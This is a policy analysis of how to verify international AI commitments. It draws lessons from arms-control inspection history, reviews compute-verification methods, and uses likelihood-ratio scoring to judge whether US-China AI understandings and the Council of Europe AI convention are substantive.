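The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied heavily on inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had eliminated more than 2,600. American inspectors visited 130 Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and both countries set up continuous monitoring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

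Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records, but the treaty's ban continued. Russia probably began secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for a ship or aircraft. Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but by combining them Russia developed a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher.

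American intelligence agencies took about six years to conclude that Russia had broken the INF Treaty with a new missile, according to FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its Russian designation, and then denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had ended by the time of the violation, but continuing them might not have exposed the missile, because inspectors had mostly visited sites connected with older missiles.

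The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Undeclared weapons are much harder to find. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The inspectorate could never confirm that declaration, and in 2017 the Syrian government used the nerve agent sarin against civilians.

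A few months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the head of the OPCW confirmed an estimate that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in Syria (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria*). Syria's new government let inspectors make 32 visits and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. They found rockets of the type used in a 2013 sarin attack that killed about 1,400 people, according to Flatoff (2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

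| Treaty | Inspection | How the breach came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A defector, 14 years after the treaty took effect |
| INF Treaty | Until 2001 | American intelligence, several years after secret development began |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in Syria | Yes, but with limited cooperation | Attacks and gaps in the declaration, then a new government opened the sites |

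Inspectors did not find Assad's hidden rockets while he ruled, but for a decade they reported publicly that they could not confirm his declaration, which warned other governments. An assessor of AI commitments should likewise treat "unable to confirm" as a separate verdict and not count it as compliance.

### Which broken AI promises would anyone notice?

| Promise | What a breach might look like | Who could notice | What a clean record is worth |
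|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | No document by the deadline | Anyone | A great deal |
| Create an agency | No staff, budget or output | Anyone who reads public records | A great deal |
| Test models before release | Skipped or superficial tests | Employees, and outside testers with access | Something, if outsiders run the tests |
| Limit the size of training runs | A larger run than declared, or one at a hidden site | Employees, data center operators, intelligence agencies | Little at present |
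| Keep humans in control of weapons | Software that acts without human approval | Members of the armed forces concerned | Almost nothing |

Outsiders can partly check safety testing, but a published report shows only that somebody ran a test. The developer may have tested one version of a model and released another, or chosen easy questions. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, therefore treats the ability to confirm that a developer did its safety testing properly as part of AI verification.

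Weapons are the hardest case to check. Inspectors can examine the engine and fuel that determine a missile's range, but a software update could remove the need for human approval from a drone without changing its appearance. Even an inspector who found the right software would know little about what the drone ran the next day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that no method of examining an AI system yet gives evidence that all experts would accept. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would therefore be hard to check even if they had published a text.

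The easiest breaches to see are often the least dangerous. A scorecard that gives all five promises equal weight could therefore show high compliance based mainly on documents and agencies, even if the assessor knew almost nothing about training or weapons.

### What outsiders can verify about AI development

Most proposals for verification focus on AI chips, because they are physical objects and large models need thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims it is, and checking that the state has no undeclared computing elsewhere.

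| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of breach | Usable now, but reliability is uncertain |
| National intelligence and satellite images | Large hidden data centers | In use now |
| Visits to declared data centers | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Records of chip production and sales | Who owns the chips | Partly available |
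| Devices attached to networks and power supplies | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Pilots |
| New security features inside chips | What each chip has computed | Mostly research |

Methods that depend on people are available soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. The Soviet program employed many people and went undiscovered for years, so these methods may be unlikely to expose a breach by a state that tightly controls its scientists.

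Inspectors can confirm that a building contains 10,000 chips, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Under one proposal, a device records all traffic entering and leaving a data center as hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. The verifier keeps the codes but can't read the data from them. Later, the developer shows that its declared work matches the codes. Any unexplained traffic suggests undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops such a method, but it can't find undeclared data centers.

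The developer would still have to reveal its data to someone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data center. It would check the data against the agreed rules and report only the result. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" in the same period.

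Devices outside the chip could be introduced sooner than new features inside it, because manufacturers could add them to existing equipment, perhaps after only months of concentrated work. New chip features would take years to design and spread, and a rival would have trouble confirming that they contained no hidden functions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise found that most of the hardware methods best suited to treaties still needed research, and that the methods ready for use were of limited help in verifying a treaty.

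*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that engineers have started to build some of this equipment. One of the companies involved, Amodo, describes its pilot system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system runs on a single rack of chips and repeats a developer's computations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its methods and publish the results, including failures. Those results will be more informative than a successful demonstration, since a real violator would also try to defeat the system.

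### How large a data center could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure data centers by the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with the same computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and has large, distinctive cooling equipment. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with the equivalent of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

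Whether a state could secretly break a limit on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, depends on how high the limit is. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, while some proposed treaties would ban training above 10²⁷. If each H100 chip does 400 trillion useful calculations per second, a plausible rate, the times needed to reach these thresholds are as follows.

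| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10 months | 79 years | Good |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 month | 8 years | Poor without deliberate concealment |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 10 months | Poor even with concealment |

A state could therefore exceed the lower computing limit at a site that satellites would probably miss. To exceed the higher limit within a year, it would need a site that is hard to hide, or many small sites working together. But better training methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so negotiators may have to keep lowering the limit until it is too low to enforce.

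Sales records help narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than the public evidence suggests they can.

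Research is harder to monitor than chips because a better training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and notes that some are not ready to use.

### Is accepting inspection the best evidence of a real commitment?

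Inspections burden cheaters more than honest signatories, and little can replace them when breaches are invisible. Simmons (2010) notes in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that concern for reputation may do little to sustain agreements when others have trouble observing conduct. Baker and colleagues write that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation, and that other parties could presume the refusal was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

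The objection to a test based on openness is that honest states also have secrets. A data center may hold military plans as well as AI models, and an inspector could steal a model worth billions of dollars. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers led the work by Harack and colleagues, accepts that a verification scheme suitable for ordinary data may be impractical for state secrets. On this view, the test would favor states with little to protect. A country without frontier developers could accept any inspection of frontier training because it would have no such training to inspect.

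The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because accepting inspection is strong evidence of good faith, while refusing it is weaker evidence of bad faith. Suppose 100 governments with AI developers sign a limit on training, and 60 of them intend to keep it. When asked to accept inspectors, 24 of those 60 refuse in order to protect secrets, and 38 of the 40 that intend to cheat also refuse. Then 36 of the 38 governments that accept (95%) are honest, as are 24 of the 62 that refuse (39%).

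Now suppose new equipment lets inspectors check computing without seeing any secrets, and only 3 honest governments still refuse inspection. Those 3 would account for just 7% of the 41 refusals. Research on verification would therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, even before inspectors caught anyone.

These figures rest on the assumption that inspectors would probably find a breach. Syria accepted inspectors in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, but kept some of its chemical weapons. Consent to inspections can also expire, as it did under the INF Treaty. Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it had renounced. Destroying a missile comes closer to such a guarantee than letting inspectors count it.

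Even a thorough inspection can show only that a signatory complied with a limit, not whether the limit changed its plans. But accepting inspectors can be an effect of the commitment, since few governments would open their data centers to a rival without an agreement.

When a government refuses inspection, an assessor should look at what it offers instead. A government with honest concerns about secrecy can propose that inspectors use sealed instruments, delay access until information is less sensitive, or keep its AI data centers away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. It can also fund research on methods it would accept. American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss such options together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). A government that rejects every method, proposes none and funds no research gives outsiders much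 less reason to believe that secrecy is its only concern.

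## Weighing the indicators together, with two worked cases

Nearly every indicator has a second possible explanation. A government that refuses inspection may be hiding a breach or protecting a military secret, and one that funds a testing agency may have planned to do so years before it made any commitment. An assessor therefore needs several indicators and a way to combine them that doesn't automatically let five weak ones outweigh one strong one.

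### The indicators in one table

An indicator's rating in the table depends on how much more likely it is to appear with one kind of commitment (substantive or performative) than with the other. A weak indicator is up to 1.5 times as likely, a moderate one 1.5 to 3 times, and a strong one more than 3 times. These ratings are rules of thumb that an assessor should adjust to the case.

| Look for | Where | Points to | Strength | How it misleads |
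|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct already matched the promise | Earlier budgets and policies | Performative | Strong | Change in anticipation of signing |
| Specific duty with a date | Official text | Substantive | Weak | Restates an existing plan |
| Way out at the signatory's discretion | Official text | Performative | Moderate | May never be used |
| Most of the burden falls on non-signatories | List of signatories | Performative | Moderate | Joint market rules may follow |
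| New money taken from other work | Budget documents | Substantive | Moderate | Old funds, new name |
| Opponent gave way because of the promise | Memos, hearings | Substantive | Strong | Officials cite whatever helps |
| Valuable option given up | Launch dates, test reports | Substantive | Strong | A fault or a law explains it |
| Law that copies the promise | Successive drafts | Substantive | Moderate | Bill came first |
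| Forum that reviews old promises | Agendas, national reports | Substantive | Weak | Governments grade themselves |
| Someone able to impose a cost | Courts, buyers, insurers | Substantive | Moderate | Empty threat |
| High compliance score | Published audits | Substantive | Weak | Easy promises |
| Inspectors admitted | Visit reports | Substantive | Strong | Undeclared sites |
| Every form of inspection refused | Negotiating record | Performative | Moderate | Genuine secrets |
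| Silence after a reasonable wait | Public records | Performative | Moderate | Work in private |

It makes sense to start with the first row, because a promise that requires nothing new can do well on many of the others.

### Combining indicators with odds

The assessor first needs a narrow question about one promise, one signatory (or a small group) and one date. The next step is a starting estimate of how likely the promise is to be substantive, based on what similar commitments have achieved. Each indicator then raises or lowers that estimate according to its likelihood ratio:

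likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the indicator if the promise is substantive / chance of seeing it if the promise is performative

A ratio above 1 favors "substantive" and one below 1 favors "performative". The assessor multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn, as in the earlier calculation about clean inspection records.

Suppose a government has promised to have frontier models tested before release, and the assessor starts at 20%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

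| Indicator | If substantive | If performative | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| New money for testing | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| An older budget request asked for some of it | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Regulators delayed a launch after a failed test | 20% | 4% | 5 | 1.875 | 65% |

If regulators had not delayed any launch, the last ratio would have been 80/96, or 0.83, and the probability would have fallen from 27% to 24%. A delayed launch is strong evidence, but the assessor learns little from its absence, because even most substantive promises never face such a test.

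Nobody has counted what share of AI commitments changed conduct, so the starting estimate is a judgment. Research on human-rights treaties supports a low estimate for a treaty with no penalties. An assessor who starts low for that reason would count the same fact twice by also entering "no penalties" as an indicator.

Related indicators cause a similar error. Suppose a government names a ministry to carry out its promise, gives it a budget and hires staff. Each step, taken alone, is three times as likely if the promise is substantive, but a single cabinet decision may have produced all three.

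| How the assessor treats the three facts | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 87% |
| As partly related | 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 | 57% |
| As one decision | 3 | 43% |

In the middle row, the ratio for each later fact takes the earlier facts into account. Among governments that have named a ministry, 90% of those with substantive promises also provide a budget in this example, but so do 60% of those with performative promises, so the ratio is only 1.5. Ignoring the connection between the facts raises the estimate from 57% to 87% without justification.

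News coverage invites the same mistake. If ten outlets report what one official said on television, the assessor still has one witness.

### When a plain checklist is better

A checklist only counts how many indicators are present, so it can rank a commitment above another that is more likely to constrain behavior. For example, a checklist might have eight weak indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when present and 0.85 when absent, and two strong ones, each with a ratio of 5 when present and 0.3 when absent. A commitment with only the eight weak indicators scores 8, and one with only the two strong indicators scores 2. If the indicators are independent and each commitment starts with a 20% probability of constraining behavior, the probability falls to 9% for the first and rises to 63% for the second.

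Checklists are still useful. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple sums with equal weights often predict outcomes better than experts' overall impressions, partly because people apply their own weights inconsistently. A checklist suits a comparison of forty governments by several coders, when little is known about each government and every answer has to be easy to defend. Odds suit a close study of one or two signatories, where the evidence varies greatly in strength and some of it conflicts. Because odds also leave an assessor more room to choose ratios that produce the answer they wanted, two people should write down their ratios separately before comparing them.

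The two cases below are about whether each promise will have changed the signatory's behavior in the promised direction by the end of 2029. The ratios are illustrative judgments, each with a low and a high value. Multiplying the low values together gives the low end of each result, and multiplying the high values together gives the high end.

### Case one: what Washington and Beijing have agreed

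Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting. The statement required nothing new of the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already kept a human involved in such decisions. China had not made a comparable public promise before, but there is no public evidence that it had planned to hand the decision to a machine.

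Formal talks had a weaker record. The two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the visit brought AI into a more pragmatic setting. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would deliver.

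Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its text on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits, promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and includes an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. The seventh item on the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording.

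Two official texts therefore support the channel, but neither is detailed. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. China's statement ran to one page, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than the list, saying that the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

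The leaders' comments suggest different ambitions. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not drift toward global governance, according to Stan.

The evidence from Shenzhen in November is thinner. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*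 (2026). The evidence for the promise about military decisions is Bessent's television interview the next day.

Its scope varied even within that interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human, as AsiaOne reported. A drone that picked its own target in a minor raid would break the first version but perhaps not the other two.

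China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions none of the three. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but includes only a general remark by Xi on human control of AI. China may have left out the military point because it was sensitive, or because that remark was all Xi had agreed to.

There is a small precedent for the second explanation. In September the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list used "AI" throughout, and its foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). The Chinese report from Shenzhen uses the new term in Trump's remarks and the old one in Xi's. An American account of what Xi accepted can evidently be broader than China's own.

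| Promise | What the United States published | What China published | Set up by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | A sentence in the summary | The same point | Nothing to set up |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A sentence in the fact sheet | A near-identical sentence | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A sentence in the fact sheet | A near-identical sentence | No channel announced |
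| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | An official's interview | Only a general line on human control | No explanation of how it would work |

The Korea Times interpreted the promised November exchange as the leaders' meeting itself. If a conversation between the presidents counts as an exchange, they kept that promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

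Chip policy moved in the opposite direction from the diplomacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that China had ordered few of them.

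### Scoring the two newest promises

The incident channel and the military promise in "the US-China understanding" need separate scores because the evidence for them differs so much. The question for each part is whether it will change what at least one of the two governments does.

| | Humans in military decisions | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10–20% | 20–35% |
| How the two governments describe it | 0.5–0.8 | 1.5–2 |
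| Whether it requires anything new | 0.4–0.7 | 1.5–2 |
| Record of earlier promises of the same kind | 1.1–1.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Progress so far | Counted in the first ratio | 0.7–0.9 |
| Chip controls | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 2–17% | 19–61% |

The channel gets a higher starting estimate because rivals have found such links useful before. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. A channel also requires little sacrifice, and non-binding agreements seem to work best when they demand little.

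The second ratio is the main reason the results differ. The two countries have no dedicated line for AI incidents, so if one opens, it will be hard to explain without the agreement. Keeping humans involved in military decisions is closer to existing policy, since a Pentagon directive already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to Tanner and colleagues, Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, with a 90-day deadline that expired in early September. If the Pentagon finished on time, its new rules can't be a result of the Shenzhen meeting. The order also required officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. That doesn't conflict with keeping humans involved, but it shows that the government resists outside limits on its use of AI.

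Earlier promises count slightly in favor of the military understanding, because two American administrations of different parties have now described similar agreements with Xi. Earlier promises count against the channel, however. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, although the two militaries already had ways to reach each other. In September 2026 they still had not concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, and agreed only to do so as soon as possible.

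The ratio for progress on the channel is close to 1 because two months is a short time to build one. For the military understanding, the missing explanation and the missing text probably have the same cause, so the table counts them once.

The new chip controls are unfriendly, but they get a ratio of 1 because neither government had promised anything about chips, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. Rivals that trust each other less may also have more use for an incident channel. An assessor who thinks the controls will make China abandon the talks should use a ratio below 1 and give evidence, such as a canceled meeting.

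### Case two: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025.

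Ratification has been slower, and no signatory had ratified a year after the opening. The Council's treaty office keeps the current list online, and an assessor should check it on the day of the assessment. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not towards the three. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, so a fifth ratification on 10 March would bring it into force on 1 July.

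The convention's main duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to these. They must also give people a way to complain, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention is far stronger on obligation than any summit declaration, because it lists these duties as things a party "shall" do.

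Four features reduce how much it requires:

- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defense is outside the treaty altogether.
- It mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
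- Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. It declares which it has chosen and can change the declaration later.
- Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so one with suitable laws already can comply by keeping them.

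The second of these matters most for frontier AI. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the convention clearly applied. The Paris Declaration's promise on shutdown mechanisms covers both stages.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must have an independent body at home to supervise compliance. The Conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations but can't fine anyone, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention therefore gets a "yes" on review, a "yes" on a deadline, at least for reporting, and a "no" on consequences. It does better on these questions than the Paris Declaration did.

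How much the convention constrains frontier developers depends largely on the United States. The Biden administration signed it, but the current administration opposes international oversight of AI. China has not signed. If every signatory except the United States ratified the convention, it would cover at most 5% of frontier development, using the invented weights from earlier.

### Scoring the European Union and Switzerland

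Whether the convention constrains behavior depends on the signatory. It would constrain the EU if it changed how the EU regulates AI. Switzerland had no general AI law when it signed, so the convention would constrain it by leading it to adopt protections that it would not otherwise have adopted.

| | European Union | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Existing law and plans | 0.2–0.5 | 0.6–0.9 |
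| Conduct since deciding to join | 0.6–0.9 | 3–6 |
| Reporting to a Conference of the Parties | 1–1.2 | 1–1.2 |
| Result | 1–12% | 17–62% |

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval more than three months before the convention opened for signature, and the European Commission has presented the Act as the way the EU will implement the treaty. The EU therefore resembles the cautious driver who was already below the speed limit. Its later conduct further lowers the estimate of how much the convention constrains it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems most closely match the convention's duty to manage risks, and Tanner and colleagues record that the EU postponed them by 16 months in 2026. The postponement does not necessarily breach any obligation before ratification, but signing the convention clearly did not prevent it.

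In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the convention and to change Swiss law where necessary. It named transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the main areas, and ordered a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. This is close to the best evidence process tracing can produce this early, because the government linked particular legal changes to the treaty before making them.

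Some Swiss legislation is likely even without the treaty, which is why the first ratio for Switzerland is below 1. The Swiss government had ordered a review of possible approaches to AI regulation in November 2023, before the negotiators had finished the convention. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU also have to follow the AI Act whatever Switzerland does.

The table contains no ratio for slow ratification. A government may take years because it does not care about a treaty or, like Switzerland, because it wants to change its laws first. Entry into force would matter more for the reporting duty, which starts only then.

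### Comparing the verdicts

The incident channel and Switzerland have the highest estimates, and the military understanding and the EU have the lowest. Each pair contains one informal promise and one treaty signatory, so legal form explains very little of the ranking. The highest-ranked promises require something the signatory does not already have.

The most serious objection to the low score for the military understanding is that the score relies on public silence as evidence. Leaders can instruct their armed forces privately, and neither country publishes its plans for autonomous weapons in full. If the two presidents had given such instructions, outsiders would see roughly what they see now. The high end of the range allows for this possibility, but perhaps not enough.

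For the channel, a change in conduct may do very little for safety. The two governments promised to establish a link but did not promise to use it. They could open an office on each side, which would count as acting differently because of the agreement, and then fail to use the link during an accident. An assessor who cares about safety should also ask how likely either side is to send an alert it could have withheld, and should expect that to be much less likely than a change in conduct.

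The EU verdict may understate how much the treaty could hinder later governments from repealing existing rules. European lawmakers have already delayed parts of the AI Act and could repeal some of them. Once the EU is a party, opponents of repeal could argue that it would breach an international obligation. The convention would then become substantive without adding any new rule. Its weak constraints on unreleased frontier models still limit its usefulness as a commitment on AI safety, though supporters could fairly object that this isn't a failure by the standards of a human-rights treaty.

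The main objection in the Swiss case is that the government may be citing the convention because following a European treaty is easier to defend at home than copying EU law. If it would have written much the same bill without the convention, it is using the convention only to justify the bill.

Each verdict should change when a particular event occurs. The ratios in the next table are again illustrative.

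| Promise | Event to watch for | Ratio if it happens | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in military decisions | Both governments publish the same sentence, perhaps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026 | 3 | 2–17% | 7–39% |
| Incident channel | Both name a responsible office and announce a successful test | 4 | 19–61% | 49–86% |
| Convention, European Union | Lawmakers or a court stop a further weakening of the AI Act and give the convention as a reason | 8 | 1–12% | 10–52% |
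| Convention, Switzerland | The consultation draft, due by the end of 2026, contains duties that earlier plans did not and ties them to the convention | 3 | 17–62% | 38–83% |

If these events don't happen, the estimates should fall by different amounts. If the Miami statements don't mention military AI, the estimate should fall only slightly, since trade will dominate that meeting. If neither government has named an office for incident alerts by the autumn of 2027, a year after promising the channel, a ratio of about 0.4 would be reasonable, and the range for the channel would fall to between 9% and 38%. A missing Swiss draft should count for little until it is a few months late.
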